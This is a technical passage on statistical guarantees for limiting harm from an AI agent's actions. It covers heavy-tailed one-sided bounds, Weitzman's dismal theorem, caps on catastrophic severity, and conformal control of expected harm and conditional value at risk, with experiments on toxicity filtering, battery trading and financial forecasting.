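### One-sided bounds for non-negative harm

An operator can also keep the plain average and add a margin to it. Heavy tails usually make a sample average unreliable in both directions, but for harm only underestimates are dangerous. A single extreme case can cause an overestimate, but no single case can pull the average far down, because severities are never negative. A large underestimate requires many cases to come out low together, which is exponentially unlikely.

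Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, used this asymmetry to bound the gap between true and observed loss, assuming a finite moment of order between 1 and 2. In October 2026, Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extended the method from averages to more general functions of independent data. For a plain average both results give the same bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average harm is at most

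sample average + v × ((p/(p − 1)) × ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

The proof for an average is short. For any u ≥ 0 and any p between 1 and 2, e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p. Put u = βW, where β is a positive number to be chosen later, and take averages. The average of e^(−βW) is then at most 1 − βE[W] + β^p v^p/p. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x, this limits the probability that n independent severities average t or more below their true mean to

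exp(−nβt + nβ^p v^p/p).

The best choice of β gives exp(−n((p − 1)/p) × (t/v)^(p/(p−1))), and solving for t gives the margin. The inequality for e^(−u) holds only when u is not negative, so the proof does not cover overestimates.

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.024v for p = 2, 0.097v for p = 1.5 and 0.59v for p = 1.1. If v bounds the moment of W, it also bounds the moment of the executed part at every threshold, so an operator can use the confidence bound in the method of Bates and colleagues. The guarantee then holds for 95% of calibration sets without clipping. In the example with v = 10 and a budget of 1, the method needs about 600 harmless cases, compared with 399 for the guarantee on average.

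Statisticians often protect an average against extreme values with the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. This is a poor choice for harm because a catastrophe in one block out of 21 hardly changes the median, although the catastrophe is the most useful case in the record. The guarantee is also weaker. For p = 2, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, Eshima and colleagues prove a margin of about 0.076v for the median of means, three times the margin for the plain average.

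When deferral can also do harm, the loss is no longer monotone and the operator needs a bound that holds for all settings simultaneously. Aminian gives one for a finite list of settings, and Eshima and colleagues give one for infinite families. The latter bound has an extra term that grows with the variety of the family.

According to Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, most results in learning theory assume bounded losses because the standard tools need them, and the assumption usually has nothing to do with the problem. Vladimir Vapnik published bounds based on a finite moment in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues found that his proofs seemed to be incorrect and supplied full ones. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) reaches the same rate with a different method,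 and adds that a finite average alone gives no fixed rate of this kind.

### Why the data cannot supply v

The p-th moment of severity is the average of W^p, which is non-negative and has no cap, so the result for upper confidence bounds applies to it too. Any upper bound on v that is valid for every source is infinite at least 95% of the time. Assuming a limit on a higher moment would make it possible to estimate v, but that limit would also need to be justified.

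If a record of 10,000 cases contains no harm, the estimate of v is zero, and so is the margin computed from it. But if the agent does harm of severity 10 million once in a million cases, its expected harm is 10 and the true v for p = 2 is 10,000. Even then, 99% of records of 10,000 cases would contain no harm.

For losses without a cap, Bates and colleagues instead assume a limit on the coefficient of variation c, the standard deviation of the loss divided by its average. If the average is above zero, the probability that n cases are all harmless is then at most exp(−n/(c² + 1)). With c = 100, this probability falls below 5% after about 29,960 cases, so if all of those cases are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on expected harm is zero.

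The bound can be zero because of the assumption about the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of harm is at most c times its average, harm must occur in at least one case in c² + 1. Assuming c = 100 therefore rules out any harm that occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,001 cases, including the rare catastrophes that worry operators.

When c is unknown, Bates and colleagues suggest trying a range of values or estimating it from the sample. They tested the bound with an estimated c at 90% confidence on gamma, squared-t and log-normal losses, with a lighter and a heavier tail for each. It kept its coverage, while a bound based on the bell curve fell far short for the heavier tails. All three distributions are continuous, so they almost never produce a loss of exactly zero. But most of an agent's actions do no harm, and if every loss in the sample is zero, the estimate of c is zero divided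 by zero.

Evidence for v therefore has to come from outside the calibration set, such as the size of the accounts the agent can reach or losses in similar systems. An operator can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), on testing agents with heavy-tailed losses, argues that random testing can miss a rare failure that dominates the expected loss, and proposes an adversarial search. Such a search can reveal how bad a failure gets, but the cases it finds aren't exchangeable with ordinary use, so they don't show how often the failure occurs.

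An error in v affects only the bound on the excess, the harm above the clipping level. In the example with v = 10, severities clipped at 200 and a total budget of 1, half of the budget covers clipped harm and half covers the excess. If the true v is 30, the limit of 0.5 on clipped harm still holds, but the excess could be as large as 900/200 = 4.5, and total expected harm could reach 5. If an operator publishes the two bounds separately, readers can substitute their own v.

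### The dismal theorem

The impossibility argument requires a guarantee for every source, including very strange ones. Martin Weitzman showed that putting probabilities on the possible sources and averaging over them can also produce an infinite answer. He called this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). When people are unsure about the parameters that govern a risk, learning from data still leaves a fat tail, meaning one that shrinks too slowly. If prior knowledge doesn't limit the damage narrowly enough, the tail dominates the calculation.

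In a simplified version for harm, suppose severity is W = e^Z, where Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is known, the average severity is e^(σ²/2), which is about 1.65 when σ = 1. Suppose instead that σ is unknown and the operator has ten past values of Z whose average square is 1. Under a standard prior that treats every order of magnitude of σ as equally plausible, the forecast for the next Z is a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose density at a large value z falls roughly as z^(−11).

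The exponential e^z grows faster than any power of z, so it eventually outweighs the decline in the density. The density multiplied by e^z gives the contribution to average severity from values of Z near z. It is 0.016 at z = 10, 0.25 at z = 20, about 70 at z = 30 and about 67,000 at z = 40. The contributions grow without limit, so the average is infinite. The average is infinite even with 1,000 past values, when the density falls roughly as z^(−1,001).

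In Weitzman's model, Z is the change in the logarithm of consumption. He averaged marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, which rises steeply as people become poorer. When this average is infinite, society should give up almost everything today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the average then depended on the limit and grew without bound as he relaxed it.

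William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, accepted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions. But he argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a paper on tail events in climate change, Nordhaus traced the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure.

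Nordhaus is right that a modest restriction makes the average severity finite. In the simplified version, it is enough to rule out large values of σ. The average is at most 7.4 if σ can't exceed 2, 90 if it can't exceed 3, and about 268,000 if it can't exceed 5. These limits on the average differ by a factor of up to 36,000, and the ten past values give little basis for choosing among the restrictions.

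Robert Pindyck, who contributed to a 2011 symposium on the subject with Weitzman and Nordhaus, argued that it makes little sense for marginal utility to rise without limit, and that once it has a limit, its average is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed risk can then matter more than a fat-tailed one. Suppose one agent does harm of severity 50 in 1% of cases, and another does Pareto harm with index 1 in 1% of cases. Without a cap, the second agent's expected harm is infinite. With severities capped at 100, it is about 0.06, against 0.5 for the first agent.

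Pindyck's reply works if the cap describes what people value, but a cap is harder to defend for a whole society than for one person. Even if each person's loss has a limit, the total grows with the number of people affected, and that number has no fixed limit if future generations are counted.

In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its formalism. That is reasonable. Nordhaus and Pindyck show that the infinity depends on details of the model, but neither shows where the limit on damage should be, and the size of the answer depends on that limit. The result of the Bayesian form of conformal risk control also depends on the limit, because it gives part of the weight to an unseen loss of B.

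### Whether real harm has a limit

Most harms have an upper limit in principle, if only because about eight billion people are alive. But as with account balances and customer databases, the limit helps the calibration rule only if it is small enough to be usable.

Suppose an operator measures severity in deaths and sets a budget of one expected death per million actions. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, the cap B is 8 billion, and the rule needs 8 × 10¹⁵ harmless cases before it can execute anything. Collecting and labelling them at a billion a day would take about 22,000 years. With a more practical million cases, the rule could execute actions only if B were at most one death.

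At that budget, the rate of world-ending errors could be at most about one in 8 × 10¹⁵ actions. No test could confirm a rate that low, so the operator would have to rely on an argument about how the system works, and that argument would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it contains a mistake, and that if it does, the true rate is one in a billion actions. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ × 8 × 10⁹, or 8 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per action, which is eight times the budget.

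An astronomically large cap therefore behaves almost like no cap. The mixing argument needs a harm of only about 2.7 × (n + 1)α/q to exceed the budget, and any larger cap allows a harm that large. A small change in the assumed probability of the worst outcome also outweighs all the calibration data on ordinary mistakes. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, raising that probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ adds about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to expected deaths per action, seven times the whole budget. Averaging only over the worst cases, as CVaR does, makes the result more sensitive to the cap.

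Operators who hold that no amount of convenience could make up for human extinction in effect give extinction infinite severity. Any action with a nonzero chance of causing it then has infinite expected harm, so a one-in-a-trillion chance exceeds any finite harm budget just as a one-in-ten chance does.

Such operators can avoid these difficulties by setting a separate yes/no limit on the most serious harms, because that limit needs neither a severity cap nor a moment assumption. But it treats an action that would kill one person as just as bad as one that would kill a billion.

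## Limiting the average of the worst cases

An operator who cares about how severe the worst harms are can limit the average harm over the worst 5% of cases, or some other fixed share. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks call expected shortfall.

### Quantiles and tail averages

Suppose an agent's log contains 100 proposed actions. Ninety did no harm, six had a severity of 10, three had a severity of 20 and one had a severity of 100. The average severity is 2.2. The five worst cases have severities of 100, 20, 20, 20 and 10, so their average, the CVaR over the worst 5%, is 170/5 = 34.

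The 95% quantile, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest number that at least 95% of cases don't exceed. Here it is 10. If the worst case had a severity of 10,000 instead of 100, the quantile would still be 10, but the CVaR would rise to 2,014. The quantile stays at or below 10 as long as severity exceeds 10 in at most 5% of cases, so the yes/no rule can already limit it.

CVaR doesn't fit that rule directly. Whether a case belongs to the worst 5% depends on all the other cases, so CVaR is not an average of losses that an operator can compute one case at a time. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a way around this in 2000. If L is the loss, q is the worst share and c is any cutoff, then

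CVaR ≤ c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / q.

The worst cases average at most c plus their average excess over c. Their total excess is no more than the total excess of all cases, and dividing by q spreads that total over the worst share alone. The two sides are equal when c is the quantile at which the worst share begins, so CVaR is the smallest value that the right-hand side takes over all cutoffs. In the example with q = 0.05:

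| Cutoff c | Average excess over c | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 44 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 34 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 36 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The right-hand side is an ordinary expectation with one extra number to choose. A poorly chosen cutoff makes the bound loose but never invalid.

### Confidence bounds from a sorted record

Quantile risk control, the 2022 method of Snell and colleagues, bounds CVaR for any model without assuming a shape for the loss distribution. It assumes that the n calibration cases are independent draws from one source. The method sorts their losses and computes a number bᵢ for each position i in the sorted list. In 95% of calibration sets, for every i at once, at least a share bᵢ of all cases from that source has a loss no larger than the i-th smallest calibration loss. The numbers bᵢ depend only on n and the confidence level.

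The method then constructs the most pessimistic distribution that fits these numbers. It assigns probability b₁ to the smallest recorded loss, b₂ − b₁ to the next, and so on, and assigns the remaining 1 − bₙ to the largest possible loss. The CVaR of this distribution is an upper confidence bound on the true CVaR. Its mean and all its quantiles are also upper confidence bounds on the true values, so an operator can change the risk measure after seeing the data. To compare several thresholds, the method uses the Bonferroni correction.

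Snell and colleagues tested their method on MS-COCO photographs, using a model that listed which of 80 kinds of object it detected in each. The loss, from 0 to 1, is the average of the share of present kinds the model misses and the share of absent kinds it wrongly lists. Each of 1,000 trials used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and another 1,500 to test the result. The best version of the method guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.419 on the worst 10% of photographs, and the actual average was 0.207. This average never exceeded the guarantee, although the method allows it to in 5% of trials.

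Much of the gap comes from possible losses larger than any on record. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 500 thresholds leaves 0.01% for each. At that level, with 500 photographs, the method can't rule out that 1.8% of all photographs are worse than all 500, so it has to assign those the maximum loss of 1. They make up 18% of the worst tenth, so they account for at least 0.18 of the guaranteed 0.419. A cruder bound, which allows the same margin of error at every point of the distribution, gave a looser limit of 0.971.

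Protecting the tail can also greatly weaken the guarantee on the mean. On another image collection, CIFAR-100, choosing the threshold with the lowest guaranteed CVaR instead of the lowest guaranteed mean reduced the CVaR guarantee from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the guarantee on the mean from 0.156 to 0.353.

The bounds of Snell and colleagues are wide partly because they cover every measure at once. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate only the measure the operator has chosen. They apply their method to a language model that writes several answers to each prompt. A scoring program rates the toxicity of each answer, and the system keeps the answers that score below a threshold. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept, or 0 if the system keeps none and declines to reply. Raising the threshold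 can only add answers, so the loss is monotone.

At each threshold, the method takes three steps:

1. It sorts the losses on the n calibration prompts and averages the worst share q of them.
2. It estimates how much this average would vary between calibration sets. To do so, it raises every loss below the quantile to the quantile, takes the standard deviation and divides by q√n.
3. It adds 1.645 times this figure, the usual margin for 95% confidence on a bell curve.

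The total is an upper confidence bound, and the system uses it to choose a threshold, as the method of Bates and colleagues does with a bound on the average loss.

The test used 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 40 answers to each from the model Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 prompts and tested on the other 4,000, over 15 random splits. The targets for the average over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method kept this average within its target and came closer to the target than two versions of the approach of Snell and colleagues, so it generated fewer answers before finding one it could release. The "human" ratings came from a public toxicity classifier rather than from people, and the scoring program was the same classifier retrained on a skewed sample.

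The guarantee relies on a bell curve, so it is exact only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although the paper's introduction describes it as a finite-sample guarantee. The theorem also assumes that ratings have a known range and that losses vary continuously, but most losses of an execute-or-defer gate are exactly zero. If the calibration set contains no harm, the tail average and the margin are both zero, and the method would approve any threshold. The pessimistic distribution of Snell and colleagues avoids this because it always assigns some probability to the largest possible loss.

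### Turning the tail into an ordinary loss

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their original rule could limit CVaR. Yeh and colleagues showed that it can, by applying the rule to a transformed loss. The operator fixes a cutoff c, replaces each loss L with

c + max(L − c, 0) / q,

and replaces the cap B with c + (B − c)/q. The new loss never falls as the threshold rises and never exceeds the new cap, so the rule keeps its expected value at or below α. By the inequality of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the CVaR of the original loss is then at most α too.

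Like the original rule, this one requires exchangeable cases, a monotone loss and a known cap. The cutoff must not depend on the calibration data, so Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing the one that gives the most permissive setting on separate data. The guarantee is also marginal. It covers the worst share of cases pooled over all possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set can have a CVaR above the bound.

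Yeh and colleagues tested the method on the battery described earlier, where a single setting scales the trades up or down. They set limits of 2, 5 and 10 on the average loss over the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of cases, and ran ten random seeds for each combination. The average CVaR stayed below the limit for every combination. They also trained the electricity-price forecaster with the calibration step included, so that it learned which errors would force smaller trades. This improved the battery's performance, which is mostly profit, by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibrating the forecaster only after training.

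The best cutoff was 0.0 to one decimal place for the worst 10% and 5% with limits of 2 and 5. With a cutoff of zero, the transformed loss is the ordinary loss divided by q, with profitable cases counted as zero, so the rule limits expected loss to q × α. A limit of 5 on the worst 10% and a limit of 10 on the worst 5% both become an expected-loss limit of 0.5, and the battery performed almost identically in the two settings, at 21.3 and 21.5. The best cutoff was well above zero only for the worst 1%, at 0.8, 2.0 and 4.1 for the three limits.

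The same four researchers who calibrated the language model later dropped the requirement that new cases resemble old ones. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine the transformed loss with conformal decision theory, which adjusts the threshold after each loss. After every case, their method computes the transformed loss with the current cutoff and moves the threshold by the usual rule. It then moves the cutoff towards the value that would have given the lowest total transformed loss so far. A pull towards the middle of the range steadies the cutoff early on and matters less as data accumulate. These updates keep the long-run average of the transformed losses at or below α. This limits the tail only if the changing cutoffs don't produce a much lower average than the best fixed cutoff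 would have, and Chen and colleagues prove that theirs don't. If every cutoff equalled that round's loss, for example, the transformed loss would be the ordinary loss, and the method would limit only the plain average. Cutoffs that produce a much higher average than the best fixed one make the system needlessly cautious.

If losses have a known range and the strictest setting reduces them to the minimum, the CVaR of the first T losses is at most α + C/√T, even if an adversary chooses the cases. For an average loss, the error term shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. The constant C grows steeply as the share of worst cases being averaged gets smaller. With α = 0.1 and the step size from the experiments, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 0.3 for the worst 15% after 10,000 cases. For the worst 1%, C/√T would still be about 0.1 after several hundred million cases. These are worst-case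 figures, and the method did much better in the experiments.

Another experiment filtered toxic answers from Llama 3.2-3B, with a target of 0.1 for the average of the worst 15%. The stream of answers either kept the same mix, grew steadily more toxic, or grew more toxic with sudden jumps. That average settled near 0.1 in all three cases. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept it far below the target by rejecting many more answers than necessary.

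In the other experiment, the method divided a portfolio each day between US shares (the S&P 500 index) and ten-year government bonds, using data from 1991 to 2025. The target was an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. Over rolling windows of 180 days, this average stayed close to the target, rising modestly after the dot-com crash, in 2008 and after 2020. Both experiments leave out the first 100 rounds, when the method has few past losses to learn from.

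### A substitute for expected shortfall

A 2019 revision of the international capital standard gave banks a direct reason to forecast tail averages by replacing the 99% quantile with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) uses conformal risk control to correct such forecasts, starting from a model that predicts both the quantile and the expected shortfall for the next day.

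Quantile forecasts are easy to check, since losses should exceed a 97.5% quantile on 2.5% of days. No scoring rule for expected shortfall alone gives its best average score to the true value, although one exists for the two forecasts together. Ye and colleagues therefore calibrate on a loss that they designed for the purpose:

a × (1 if the day's loss exceeds the quantile forecast) + b × min(excess / gap, M).

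The gap is the predicted expected shortfall minus the predicted quantile, and the severity term is clipped at M. The method raises both forecasts by the same amount until the expected loss is within its limit, α. The loss can't exceed B = a + bM, so the method needs at least the usual B/α − 1 calibration cases.

The tests used eight daily exchange rates, a Bitcoin series and the financial part of a public forecasting benchmark. Losses exceeded the corrected quantile forecasts 2.51% of the time, compared with a target of 2.50%. On a joint score for both forecasts, where lower is better, the method scored 0.431 and the two strongest conformal alternatives scored 0.441 and 0.439. This improvement of about 2% was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In turbulent markets, the improvement was about 4%.

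Ye and colleagues state that their method controls a substitute for expected shortfall. Suppose the model predicts a quantile of 2% and an expected shortfall of 3%, a gap of one percentage point. With a = b = 1 and M = 5, a day's loss of 7% counts as 6, and so does a loss of 30%. If the model had wrongly predicted an expected shortfall of 4%, the gap would be two points, and a day's loss of 4% would count as 2 instead of 3. The guarantee is therefore informative about expected shortfall only if the predicted gap is accurate. The violation rate of 2.51% doesn't show whether the gap is accurate, because it measures how often losses exceeded the quantile, not by how much. A standard test statistic for expected-shortfall forecasts stayed within 0.05 of zero, its ideal value, which is better evidence but carries no guarantee.

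The cases are not exchangeable either, because turbulent days come in clusters. Ye and colleagues add terms to the limit for changes in the market and for dependence between days. One price history isn't enough to establish how large these terms are, so Ye and colleagues treat their estimates as diagnostics.

### Catastrophes rarer than the worst share

For harm that is never negative, setting the cutoff to zero in the formula gives CVaR ≤ E[L]/q. CVaR is also at least the overall average, because the worst cases can't be milder than the typical one. So

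E[L] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[L]/q.

The CVaR equals the upper limit when harm occurs in at most a share q of cases, because all the harm then falls in the worst share q and the rest of that share is zeros. In the log at the start of this section, 10 of the 100 actions did harm and the average was 2.2. The CVaR is therefore 22 over the worst 10%, ten times the average, and 11 over the worst 20%, five times the average. Chen and colleagues use the same fact in the proof for their online method.

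The table compares four systems with the same expected harm.

| System | Harm | Expected harm | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in every case | 10 | 10 |
| B | 105 in 5% of cases, 5 in the rest | 10 | 105 |
| C | 200 in 5% of cases, none in the rest | 10 | 200 |
| D | 200,000 in 1 case in 20,000, none in the rest | 10 | 200 |

CVaR is the same for C and D, although D's harms are a thousand times as large. For both, limiting the average harm in the worst 5% of cases to α is the same as limiting expected harm to 0.05α.

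The equivalence extends to the calibration rule. With a cutoff of zero, a threshold passes the rule of Yeh and colleagues if

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ qα,

which is the ordinary severity-weighted rule with a harm budget of qα. A positive cutoff helps only if the harmful executions, counting the unseen case as one, make up more than a share q of the n + 1 cases. For catastrophes this rarely happens, so the CVaR rule needs as much data as the expected-harm rule. With B = 10,000 and a limit of 100 on the worst 1%, the harm budget is 1, so the minimum is again 9,999 harmless cases, or 29,956 if the guarantee has to hold in 95% of calibration sets.

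If an operator makes the worst share smaller to focus on catastrophes but keeps the limit at 100, the budget qα falls and the minimum number of cases rises. For the worst 1 in 10,000 cases, the budget is 0.01 and the minimum is 999,999 cases. Raising the limit in proportion restores the original budget and minimum.

Limiting CVaR still requires a cap. CVaR is never below expected harm, so a rule that kept CVaR within a limit for every possible source would also keep expected harm within that limit. Without a cap, only a rule that defers everything can do this. For the same reason, a 95% upper confidence bound on CVaR that is valid for every source is infinite at least 95% of the time.

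A moment assumption can replace the cap on severity, as it can for expected harm. If the p-th moment of severity is at most v^p, CVaR is at most v/q^(1/p). For p = 2, v = 10 and the worst 1% of cases, this bound is 100. To guarantee a limit of 50, an operator could use the clipping method with an expected-harm budget of 0.5, which takes 1,599 harmless calibration cases. That number depends on v, which can't be determined from the calibration data.

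Heavy tails also widen the difference between a quantile and the average beyond it, the CVaR. For Pareto harm with tail index a, the CVaR is a/(a − 1) times the quantile, so an index of 1.1 makes it 11 times as large. At an index of 1 or below, the CVaR is infinite even though the quantile is finite.

### Frequent harms of varying size

CVaR adds information beyond expected harm when harm occurs in a larger share of cases than the share CVaR averages over. Systems A and B in the table have the same expected harm, but a limit of 20 on average harm in the worst 5% of cases accepts A and rejects B. No harm budget can separate them, because both would pass or both would fail.

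The cutoff also makes the rule much less strict for frequent, mild harm than a budget of qα. Suppose an operator has 999 calibration cases and a cap of 100, and wants the worst 10% of cases to average at most 5. At some threshold, 500 of the executed actions have a severity of 4 and the rest do no harm. With a cutoff of 4, which the operator chose beforehand, none of the recorded harms exceeds the cutoff. The transformed losses then average

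4 + (100 − 4) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 4.96,

so the threshold passes. With a cutoff of zero, the result would be 21 and the threshold would fail.

This threshold would also meet an ordinary harm budget of 5, but so would one that allowed 40 harms of severity 100 and no others, because (4,000 + 100)/1,000 is 4.1. Under that second threshold, the worst tenth of all cases has an average severity of about 40, eight times the limit, so the CVaR rule would reject it at every cutoff.

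Published tests mostly involve losses that vary from case to case, such as toxicity ratings, daily market returns and errors in image labelling, and the worst share of cases contains many examples. The smallest share in the experiments above is the worst 1%, in the battery test. A database wipe that happens once in 100,000 agent actions is a thousand times rarer than that.

An operator who faces both kinds of harm can set a CVaR limit for frequent harms and a separate yes/no limit for catastrophes. If a single CVaR limit covered both, reducing the frequent harms would leave room for more catastrophes, as with a single harm budget. In system B, reducing the harms of 105 to 55 would lower the CVaR over the worst 5% from 105 to 55. The system could then cause a harm of about 50,000 in one case in 20,000 and still meet a limit of 105.
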